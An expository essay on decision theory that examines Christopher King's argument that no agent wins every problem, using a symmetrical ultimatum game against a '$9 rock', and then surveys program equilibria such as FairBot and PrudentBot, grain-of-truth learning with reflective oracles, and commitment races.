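Dai's tournament counts against one family of decision theories. Christopher King's LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* gives an argument that applies to any agent. For every agent, King describes a problem in which some other agent would get more money in its place. He takes rationality to mean winning, so he concludes that no agent is rational in every problem.

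### Two players and ten dollars

King's argument uses a variation on the *ultimatum game*, a standard example in the economics of bargaining. In the usual version, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* compares this to the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, a sale creates $3,000 of value, and they have to agree on a price, which determines how much of that value each gets.

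A causal responder accepts $1 because refusing would leave it with nothing, but an LDT responder may refuse a low offer because a proposer who can predict the refusal has a reason to offer more.

In King's *symmetrical ultimatum game*, each of two players names a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount it named. Otherwise both get nothing. Two players who name 5 get $5 each, while a player who names 9 gets $9 if the other names 1 and nothing if the other names more.

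King imagines a rock with "$9" painted on it. The *$9 rock* is a player that names 9 whatever its opponent does.

He first considers a game against an LDT agent. A causal player gets only $1, because the LDT agent can predict that the causal player will settle for whatever is left, and so names 9. A second LDT agent in the causal player's place could expect at most $5, since it would be playing against an agent like itself. The rock would get $9, provided the LDT agent reasons that nothing it does will change the rock's demand and so names 1.

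This example depends on how an LDT agent responds to rocks, and King admits that LDT is not specified well enough to determine this. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* likewise says that nobody has proved how two LDT agents would play the ultimatum game. King's general argument covers every possible response, so it avoids this problem.

### The proof

Take any agent, X, and consider what it does against the $9 rock. Either it always names 1, or it sometimes names more.

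Suppose X always names 1 against the rock. Then in the problem "play against X", the rock gets $9 every time. If X takes the rock's place, it plays against another X and gets at most $5 on average. The rock therefore does better than X in this problem.

Now suppose X sometimes names more than 1 against the rock. In the problem "play against the $9 rock", X gets $1 when it names 1 and nothing when it names more, so it averages less than $1. An agent that always names 1 gets $1 every time, so it does better than X.

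Every agent fits one of these descriptions, so no agent does best in both problems. King notes that this applies to humans too.

The limit of $5 comes from the symmetry of the game. The two players' payoffs never add up to more than $10, so their expected payoffs don't either. Two copies of X in identical positions must have the same expected payoff, so each can expect at most $5. This is true even if X chooses at random, and even if the copies' choices are correlated.

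It would not be true if the copies could tell their positions apart. If the players were numbered, X could follow the policy "player 1 names 9 and player 2 names 1", and player 1 would get $9 against its copy. Assigning the numbers by a fair coin toss would bring the average back to $5. The usual ultimatum game also has unequal positions, so an agent that always offered $1 and accepted $1 would get $9 when it made an offer to its own copy.

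The proof also assumes that X responds to the rock in the same way in both problems. X has no reason to respond differently, because the same two players meet in the same game. The problems differ only in whose result we compare with what another player would have got.

The rule that each player must name at least 1 also matters, because it means X loses a dollar by refusing to give in to the $9 rock. If players could name 0, X could face a rock that named 10 and would lose nothing by refusing.

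Every agent falls short by at least $0.40 on average in at least one of the two problems. For example, an agent that named 1 against the rock 99.9% of the time would lose only a tenth of a cent there, but the rock would average $8.99 against it, far more than the $5 that the agent could get in the rock's place. Let y be the probability that an agent X names 1 against the rock. In the game against the rock, X falls short by 1 − y dollars. In the game against X, the rock averages 9y dollars, so X falls short by at least 9y − 5 dollars whenever that is positive. The two shortfalls are equal when y is 0.6, at $0.40 each, and any other value of y makes one of them larger. Against a rock that named 7 or 8, the same calculation gives at least $0.60.

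In *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, King compares how different players would do against the same opponent. Against X, the $9 rock gets $9, while another X would get $5 or less. A commenter thought King was requiring a rational agent to do as well as its opponent, and pointed out that the rock gets nothing against another $9 rock. That is true, but against the rock, the player that does better than X is the one that always names 1. The proof doesn't identify a best player, because the player that does better than X changes with the problem.

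### Refusing some of the time

Several readers objected that a sensible LDT agent would not simply give in to the rock. They had in mind a policy that Yudkowsky suggested informally for the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. It accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

If the exponent were 1, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever it offered. Because the exponent is slightly higher, a proposer who asks for more than $5 averages a little less than $5, and so has no reason to ask for more. For example, a proposer who asks to keep $9 averages less than $5 if the probability of acceptance is below 5/9, or about 56%, and the formula gives about 55%.

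Arbital explains that the responder shouldn't refuse every unfair offer, because two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent would then get nothing. Under the formula, the responder would accept $4.99 about 99.8% of the time. It also shouldn't accept every unfair offer, because a proposer who predicted this would never offer $5.

An agent can use the same probabilities in King's game when it predicts that its opponent will name more than 5. The table gives the results, using rounded probabilities.

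| Opponent names | Probability of giving in | Opponent's average | Agent's average | Agent's payoff if it always gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | $4 |
| 7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | $3 |
| 8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | $2 |
| 9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | $1 |

With this policy, X can do best against a copy of itself, but not against the $9 rock. If X follows the policy and names 5 against its copy, each gets $5, and no other player can average more than $5 against X. The rock doesn't respond to incentives, and X averages $0.55 against it when it could have had $1. King made this reply to the readers who raised the policy. His first example assumed an agent that always gives in to the rock, but the proof also covers one that sometimes refuses.

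A defender of the policy could say that it gives up the missing $0.45 to deter players who would otherwise demand $9. That is a good reason to adopt the policy if such players are common. But the benefit comes from games against those players, not from the game against the rock, where an agent that always names 1 still does better.

People also refuse unfair offers, often more harshly than the formula recommends. In one experiment that Arbital cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers but only 20% of $1 offers. Proposers averaged $1.80 when they offered $1 and $4.80 when they offered $5. Responders who treated a rock this way would average $0.20 against it. People who scored highly on a test of careful reasoning were more lenient towards small inequalities. They seem to have accepted about 92% of $4 offers, which gave proposers an average of $5.52. A proposer who knew this would have had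 a reason to offer them less than half.

### Rocks and agents that pose as rocks

Arbital's version of the policy makes an exception for nature. A farmer should accept the grain a field yields even if the amount is unfair, because the field would yield the same amount whatever the farmer's policy was. But if a responder believes that somebody designed a robot that demands $9, it should give in with a probability of at most 55%, to stop other agents from rewriting themselves as simple programs that always demand $9.

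An LDT agent that makes this distinction always names 1 against a natural $9 rock, so the first half of King's proof applies to it. King emphasises that only a rock that nobody had made for the purpose would reliably get $9 from this agent. The agent would refuse a player who read King's argument and decided to act like the rock, and it would also refuse a robot that the player had built to name 9.

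One commenter called the game unfair by Arbital's definition, because a natural rock and a robot can follow the same policy and get different amounts. The commenter compared the game to one that pays $100 to everyone except agents that have ever used LDT.

King replied that the LDT agent is what makes the game unfair. He compared the objection to saying that a hare is the best racer in a race for tortoises because it can beat all the tortoises. He argued that if playing against LDT agents is not a fair problem, LDT agents should not count as fair agents. He suggested calling an agent allowable only if playing against it is a fair problem, and claimed that his proof still works for allowable agents.

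If fairness means what Arbital's wording suggests, both problems are fair and X still falls short in one of them. An allowable X must treat all players that always name 9 the same way, wherever they came from. If X always gives in to them, they each get $9 where X would get at most $5. If X sometimes refuses, it averages less than $1 against the rock.

Defenders of LDT can still apply the logical reading of fairness, as they do to Dai's tournament, and compare the logical consequences of naming 9 for each player. If X named 9 against a deterministic copy of itself, the copy would name 9 too, and both would get nothing. The rock can name 9 against X and get $9. On this reading, the game against X is unfair to X, even if X treats all its opponents alike.

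The game against the $9 rock is fair on either reading, since the rock names 9 whoever is playing, and an agent that always names 1 does best in it. King's two problems therefore do not refute the claim that LDT agents do best in every problem that is fair on the logical reading, as long as those agents always give in to natural rocks. An agent that also applied the 55% rule to natural rocks would do worse than one that always names 1, in a problem that even LDT's defenders have to call fair.

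A drawback of the logical reading is that a game against another follower of one's own theory may not count as a fair test of the theory. King thinks this excludes too much, because anyone who adopts a theory should expect to meet others who have adopted it.

A commenter answered that playing against one's own copy is a reasonable problem, but that King's problem is different. When every player meets its own copy, the opponent changes with the player, whereas in "play against X" the rock also faces X. The next table compares the results for an X that names 5 against its copy, 1 against the $9 rock, and 9 against a player that always names 1.

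| Player | Against its own copy | Against X | Against the $9 rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $5 | $1 |
| $9 rock | $0 | $9 | $0 |
| Player that always names 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

X does best in the left and right columns. It loses only in the middle column, where the rock benefits because X is willing to give in and because the rock is not matched against another rock.

### Who put the rock there

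Another commenter objected to treating a rock as a player. If the opponent is a rock, it gains nothing from $9, and it makes no sense to call it more or less rational than an agent with preferences. If somebody painted the number on the rock and placed it in front of the LDT agent, that person is the real opponent, and the game began earlier than King says, when that person tried to manipulate the agent.

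The point about preferences is correct, but it no longer applies if we replace the rock with a trader who likes money and has asked for nine tenths of everything since childhood, out of habit. She never chose the habit for its effect on others, and she can't drop it. An agent that gives in to natural rocks has the same reason to give in to her, so she gets $9 where the agent, in her place, would get at most $5. Since she likes money, the $9 satisfies her preferences better than $5 would. In the other half of the proof, the rock doesn't need preferences, because it is only part of the situation that X faces. A vending machine that paid $1 for pressing the right button could take its place.

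The point about whoever placed the rock is more important, because if people place rocks expecting agents to give in, a policy of giving in leads to more rocks. That is a different problem, in which the agent's policy affects what it will meet, and refusing may be best. People seem to consider how an offer came about. Arbital cites an experiment in which responders were much more likely to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. A responder who cared only about how the money was divided would have treated the two offers the same.

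This shows that an agent should often ask where a demand came from before responding. King's counterexample still holds, though, because it needs only one problem in which the demand has no particular origin. His critic could reasonably say that natural rocks with prices painted on them are rare, which would make the counterexample unimportant in practice. But a claim about every problem has to cover rare ones too.

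The same commenter objected that doing better in one case doesn't make an agent more rational, just as winning the lottery doesn't make it rational to have bought that ticket. King answered that his LDT agent knows what the game is and who its opponent is. Someone who buys a losing ticket lacks information that would have changed their choice. X has all the relevant information in both of King's problems and still gets less than another player would.

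King argued that an LDT agent can regret its decision theory, which he thought people believed was impossible. On that belief, if some other agent did better, the LDT agent could act as that agent would, so it would never need to become a different kind of agent. This works in Newcomb's problem but fails in King's game, because the opponent can tell that the LDT agent did not have to name 9, and refuses. The LDT agent would get more if it had always been a $9 rock, but it can't make that true now.

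### Environments that penalise a particular agent

A commenter asked whether King had merely found a complicated version of a simpler argument. For any decision procedure that a computer can run, one can describe an environment that computes what the procedure will do and makes that act the worst one, so the procedure does worse there than it would by choosing at random. This is called a *diagonal* argument, after a mathematical method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

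Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a game that can serve as an example. A predictor who has the agent's source code offers it two boxes, A and B, and the agent may take one. The predictor puts −$1 in the box that she expects the agent to take and $3 in the other. (Taking the −$1 means paying a dollar.)

Casper uses this game to show a weakness in causal decision theory. Suppose the agent thinks that the −$1 is in box A with probability p. Taking box A then seems worth 3 − 4p dollars, and taking box B seems worth 4p − 1 dollars. These add up to 2, so at least one box always seems worth $1 or more. The causal agent therefore plays, takes that box and loses a dollar, then does the same in the next round. An agent that took account of the prediction would decline to play.

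The game can be an argument against every agent only if playing is compulsory. Any agent whose choice is predictable then loses $1 a round. An agent that tosses a coin the predictor can't foresee gains an average of $1 a round, because it is equally likely to take either box. This supports the commenter's claim that a predictable procedure can do worse than chance. But it doesn't show that no agent does best, because an agent is free to toss the coin. If the predictor always models whoever is playing and can work out the odds they use, no agent can average more than the coin-tosser's $1.

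A stronger version of the environment models one particular agent, X, even when another agent is playing. It calculates how often X would take each box and puts the $3 in the one X would take less often. If X takes that box with probability q, X averages 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 dollars, which is at most $1 because q is at most one half. An agent that always took that box would get $3. So for every X whose odds the environment can compute, including an X that tosses coins, some other agent would do better.

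The stronger version is short and general, but defenders of a theory find this kind of problem easiest to dismiss, because its rules mention X by name and exist only to make X lose. The problem resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's example of punishing anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona.

King's problems are less contrived. In one, the opponent is another X, which is playing for its own money and has no wish to harm anyone. In the other, the opponent is a rock that would name 9 against anybody. A defender can say at most that the first problem is unfair on the logical reading, and that problem can arise without anyone building a hostile predictor. King agreed that his result could be called a "no free lunch" theorem for decision theory, but distinguished it from the theorem of that name about search and optimisation, under which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every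 possible problem. King's proof takes no average and doesn't imply that all agents are equally good.

### Best by a prior, or best of the agents on offer

King still thinks LDT is probably the best decision theory so far. He concludes only that nobody can prove that it always wins, and that replacing it with another theory wouldn't help. He suggests that people may need a new definition of rationality, and one option he mentions is following LDT, even in problems where LDT agents don't win.

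Defenders of LDT already say something close to this about some unfair problems. Yudkowsky imagines a judge, Alpha, who reads each agent's source code and rewards only alphabetizing agents. He grants that their algorithm is the most useful one to have when facing Alpha, and says an LDT agent would agree, while still calling the algorithm irrational. Defenders of LDT could say the same about the $9 rock.

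But causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Anyone who calls the rock's winnings merely useful cannot argue against causal theorists just by pointing out that one-boxers get rich. They have to argue that Newcomb's predictor treats agents fairly and King's opponent does not, which leads back to the dispute over what fairness means.

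King's proof shows that no agent does best in every problem, no matter which decision theory it follows, if any. The proof does not rule out two weaker claims, either of which would be enough for many purposes.

An agent that follows the best policy according to its prior may still lose in some of the games it might face. For example, suppose an agent must settle in advance how it will respond to any player that names 9. A fraction s of its opponents will be strategic players who can predict its response. They will name 9 if this would bring them more than $5 on average, and 5 otherwise. The rest will be natural $9 rocks, which name 9 no matter what.

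If the agent always gives in, it gets $1 from everyone. If it gives in 55% of the time, the strategic players name 5 and leave it $5, while it gets an average of $0.55 from the rocks. When a fraction s of its opponents are strategic, the second policy has an expected payoff of 5s + 0.55(1 − s) dollars, which is more than $1 if s is above about 0.1. The agent should therefore sometimes refuse if s is above that threshold and always give in if it is below. Neither policy is best in every game, but for any given prior, one of them is the right choice.

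This claim is weaker than it may sound, because it compares only policies the agent itself could follow. If X's prior puts all its weight on a game against another X, the rock would still have a higher expected payoff in X's place. X follows the best policy available to it, given that its copy will follow the same one, but it can't have the rock's advantage of being different from its opponent.

The other claim is that an LDT agent does at least as well as any agent that someone could choose to become or build. A commenter applied this to AI systems. If designers built a $9 rock because King's argument had convinced them that rocks do well, an LDT opponent would accept its demand a little less than 5/9 of the time, so the rock would average slightly less than $5. An LDT agent in its place would probably get $5 by agreeing to an even split. The designers would therefore have no reason to prefer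 the rock, even though a natural one would have earned $9.

This defence works only if the opponent can tell why the designers built what they did. An opponent that saw only the rock's code couldn't distinguish a natural rock from one written to exploit it, because both would contain the same instruction, "name 9". If it gave in to both, the designers would get $9 by building a rock. If it refused to give in to either, it would lose money against every natural rock. Similarly, a designer in Dai's three-player game gains by submitting a causal agent.

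## What the agent must know about its opponent and the game

An opponent's code determines what the opponent will do, though it doesn't show why somebody wrote it, so an agent that can read the code has about as much information as it could use. Most agents have less. They may know the rules of a game but not who they are playing, or they may have to learn the rules as they play.

### Programs that read each other's code

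In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving them with at most 1.

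The arrangement is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs will defect if somebody adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't affect how it runs. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

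Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study the program *FairBot* in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to guess because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and without a hint all of them got it wrong at first. Slepnev proved that they cooperate using Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let A be the sentence "the first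 FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the code, if B is provable, then A is true, because the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. In the same way, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, since the argument uses only the code and elementary facts about proofs.
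5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. A program could defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two of these programs defect against each other. FairBots do better because they cooperate when their proof search succeeds.

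Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided that both sets are strong enough to prove everything the argument needs.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs, one that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and one that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to cooperate with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Without the assumption, Peano arithmetic can't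 rule out such a proof.

The table shows what each program gets:

| Program | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot against the possible objection that it is unfair, using the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for its not mutating. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

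They also looked for a sense in which a program like PrudentBot might be the best possible, and ran into several obstacles. For any program X, for example, one can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent. King later reached a similar conclusion with the $9 rock, although an opponent that singles out X is easy to dismiss.

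Another of their examples, *TrollBot*, is harder to dismiss. It cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It responds to what a program does, not how it is written, so the game seems fair by Arbital's definition. Yet no deterministic program can do best against both DefectBot and TrollBot. If a program X cooperates with DefectBot, it gets 0 in that game instead of the 1 it could get by defecting. If X defects against DefectBot, TrollBot defects against X, and X gets at most 1 against TrollBot, whereas a program that provably cooperates with DefectBot could get 3 by defecting against TrollBot.

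The argument has two cases, like King's, but neither opponent is a copy of X. A defender of updateless decision theory can reply that X should choose by its prior. If X expects to meet DefectBot with probability d and TrollBot with probability t, then by cooperating with DefectBot it loses d and gains 2t on average, so it should cooperate if t is more than half of d. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally. If they are right, t is close to zero.

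### Limited searches and simulated opponents

Because no real program can search through infinitely many proofs, Critch considers a FairBot that stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. If k is too small, the program finds no proof and defects. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The result extends to pairs of different programs, as long as each one searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

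In a comment on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a reader objected that any interesting agent is either too complex for others to prove that it cooperates, or can be exploited by those who prove it. FairBot can't be exploited this way, because the proof that it cooperates depends on the opponent cooperating too. The worry about complexity is more serious. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. FairBot would defect against such an opponent, even one willing to cooperate.

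A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent, if it has a way to keep the simulations from continuing forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, this program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without looking. Each program back up the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

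However, the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. If ε is 5%, the program averages 0.95 against DefectBot instead of 1, and DefectBot averages 1.10. Defecting still isn't worthwhile, because a program that cooperates gets 2. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is the best reply whenever ε is below one half.

Oesterheld shows that his ε-grounded program also cooperates with the original FairBot. FairBot can prove that the program will cooperate if FairBot does. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates too. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded program doesn't always defect against DefectBot. The two cooperate if PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with a high enough probability. So people who write their programs separately, using quite different methods, can still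 cooperate.

The method breaks down with three players because each program then has two others to simulate. If ε is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. There would be about 600 simulations at the tenth level, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels of simulation. Simulated programs get a shorter part of the sequence, so the process ends.

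With this shared random sequence, programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach together that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulating each other can't sustain all of these outcomes without shared randomness. Programs written by strangers may have no shared source of randomness, or no reason to trust one.

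Barasz and colleagues claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation between programs is possible, because their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. They also note that FairBot's method gives no guidance when several outcomes are reasonable and the players prefer different ones. In King's game, for example, one program might name 5 if it can prove that its opponent names no more than 5, while another holds out for 6. Reading each other's code perfectly would not settle which program should give way.

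### An unknown opponent

King assumed that the agent in his argument knows both the game and its opponent, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. If X knows the rules but can't tell whether it is playing a $9 rock or a copy of itself, it must choose its number in the same way against both.

Both cases of his proof still apply. If X always names 1, a player that names 9 would do better against X's copy. If X sometimes names more, a player that always names 1 would do better against the rock.

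But it is harder to call X irrational for falling short when it doesn't know its opponent. King answered the lottery objection by saying that X has all the relevant information, which is no longer true in this case. A player that always names 1 does better against the rock only because its choice happens to suit a rock, and it would do badly against a copy of itself. It is fairer to ask what X should do given how likely each opponent is.

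Suppose the opponent is a $9 rock with probability r and otherwise a copy of X that is equally uncertain. If X always names 5, its copy does too, so X gets $5 against a copy and nothing against a rock, for an average of 5(1 − r) dollars. If X always names 1, it gets $1 against either. Naming 5 is better when 5(1 − r) is more than 1, or r is below 0.8. If X could identify its opponent, it would name 5 against a copy and 1 against a rock, for an average of 5(1 − r) + r dollars.

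| Probability of a rock | Always name 5 | Always name 1 | Identify the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $4.20 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.8 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| 0.9 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.40 |

At r = 0.5, identifying the opponent raises X's best expected payoff by $0.50, so X should pay up to that much for a perfectly reliable test. The information is worth more when rocks are somewhat more common, and very little when nearly every opponent is the same kind.

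An unreliable test may not help X. Suppose the test identifies rocks and copies correctly with probability a, and each copy runs its own test. If X follows the result, it averages a dollars against a rock and 5a + (1 − a) dollars against a copy. At r = 0.5, its overall average is 0.5 + 2.5a dollars. X would average $2.50 by ignoring the test and naming 5, so it should follow the test only if a is above 0.8.

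X can sometimes do better by choosing at random. When r is 0.8, the two fixed numbers are both worth $1. If X instead names 1 seven times in nine and 9 the rest of the time, it averages about $1.09, because it sometimes gets $9 against a copy that has named 1. This works only if the copies choose independently, because copies that shared random numbers would always name the same amount.

These calculations give X a sensible choice for each value of r, but X still has to determine r. The calculations also assume that every opponent is either a rock or a copy. If some opponents were people who asked for $6, X would also need the probability of facing one and some idea of how they would respond to its policy.

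### Learning how the others play

An agent that plays many rounds can learn about its opponents from what they do. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know their own payoffs and repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and chooses the best reply. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

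A prior that meets this condition contains a *grain of truth*. The condition is hard to meet when the other players are also learning, even though the probability can be as small as one likes. A player's best reply to a range of strategies is often more complicated than any of them. If both players in a game choose best replies, each player's prior has to include a strategy as complicated as that player's own. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to any mixture of its members.

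Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. There is one strategy for each t, and one that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. Two such players will either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever. But if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best replies are no longer in the set.

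Leike and colleagues build a much larger set, which contains every strategy that a computer can run. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question has the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

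This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 1 only if the answer is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is then allowed to answer at random.

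A player with access to the oracle can use it to find a best reply, even when the other players also use it. The player compares two acts by asking the oracle about a program whose output depends on which act is worth more. If the acts are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, but either act is then a best reply.

A reflective oracle is weaker than the halting oracle that Slepnev's proof-based agent used, because it doesn't determine for every program whether that program will stop. A computer can approximate a suitable reflective oracle with answers that eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell when they have settled, so this is far from a practical method.

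### Learning the game as well

When players don't know the rules, a prior that contains a grain of truth may still discourage them from experimenting. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Neither knows these rules, or even that there is another player. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three.

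Both players could do better. The first would win every round by always playing heads, and the second would win two thirds of them by always playing tails. But suppose each player's prior makes it almost certain that if it ever departs from its habit, it will never be rewarded again. Then neither departs, so neither finds out that this belief is false. Updating on evidence doesn't help, because the players never collect the evidence they need.

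Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its probabilities and picks again. It therefore tries actions that it would reject if it weighed all its hypotheses together. If all the players do this and the rules of the game are computable, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1.

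Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say the 2016 paper lacked a full proof for the known, repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, and they provide one. They also improve the treatment of games whose rules the players don't know, and apply reflective oracles to an agent that predicts its own future choices instead of planning them.

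Their main assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. When an exact tie leaves the oracle free to answer at random, the players' beliefs about each other are consistent only because they share its answers. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They think it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself and its environment has less need to agree with strangers.

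According to an older impossibility argument, if payoffs in the coin game differed by tiny random amounts, players would almost never be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they would have no reason to randomise. They would then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predicted. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies doesn't allow such arbitrary adjustments, and that the oracle can make the values of the two acts exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the result depend on a very finely tuned device.

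Even with such an oracle, an agent can learn to play an equilibrium and still do badly. In a single round of King's game, any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium. If one player names 9 and the other names 1, neither can do better by changing only their own number, so learning can leave one player with $1 a round. The guarantee for Thompson sampling also covers only how well an agent does from its present position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects by experimenting still counts as successful if it makes the best of what is left.

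In both papers, players who have seen the same history choose their next actions independently. Each player works out its best reply while holding the others' present choices fixed, as a causal agent does. Two copies playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma would defect, however well they predicted each other. So a reflective oracle helps an agent form beliefs about other players, but it doesn't supply the logical dependence that updateless decision theory relies on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes "decoupled" Bayesian agents from "embedded" ones and defines a separate kind of equilibrium for embedded agents.

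In *infra-Bayesian learning*, which Kosoy works on, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. This lets an agent that understands only part of its environment form a hypothesis without assigning a probability to everything that might happen. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the set.

In King's game, for example, an agent might know only that the probability of meeting a rock is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the worst case, 0.7, naming 5 is worth 5 × 0.3 = $1.50, more than the $1 from naming 1. If the range extended to 0.9, the worst-case value of naming 5 would fall to $0.50, so the agent would name 1. A Bayesian who settled on a probability of 0.6 would name 5 and expect $2. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up some expected money so that it doesn't have to trust a precise probability.

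An agent of this kind needs one of its partial descriptions to be true, but it doesn't need a complete model of an opponent as complicated as itself. If the true description contains little information, the guarantee will be weak. To learn by making mistakes, the agent must also be able to recover from them.

### When learning first means giving way

So far, more information has helped the agent or made no difference, but in bargaining it can do harm. Suppose a player in King's game can bind itself to name 9 before the other player decides. If the other player learns of the commitment, its best reply is to name 1. The result is a *commitment race*, in which each player wants to commit first, but both get nothing if both commit to 9.

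Suppose each player can either commit to 9 without looking at what the other has done, or look first and give the best reply. If both look, neither finds a commitment, and they agree on $5 each. The table gives the first player's payoff:

| | Other player looks | Other player commits |
|---|---|---|
| Look | $5 | $1 |
| Commit to 9 | $9 | $0 |

If the other player looks with probability p, committing is worth 9p dollars and looking is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 dollars. Committing is better when p is above 0.2. If two players with the same information reach an equilibrium where both use the same probabilities, each commits 80% of the time and averages $1.80. In 64% of games, both commit and get nothing. They would get $5 each if neither could commit.

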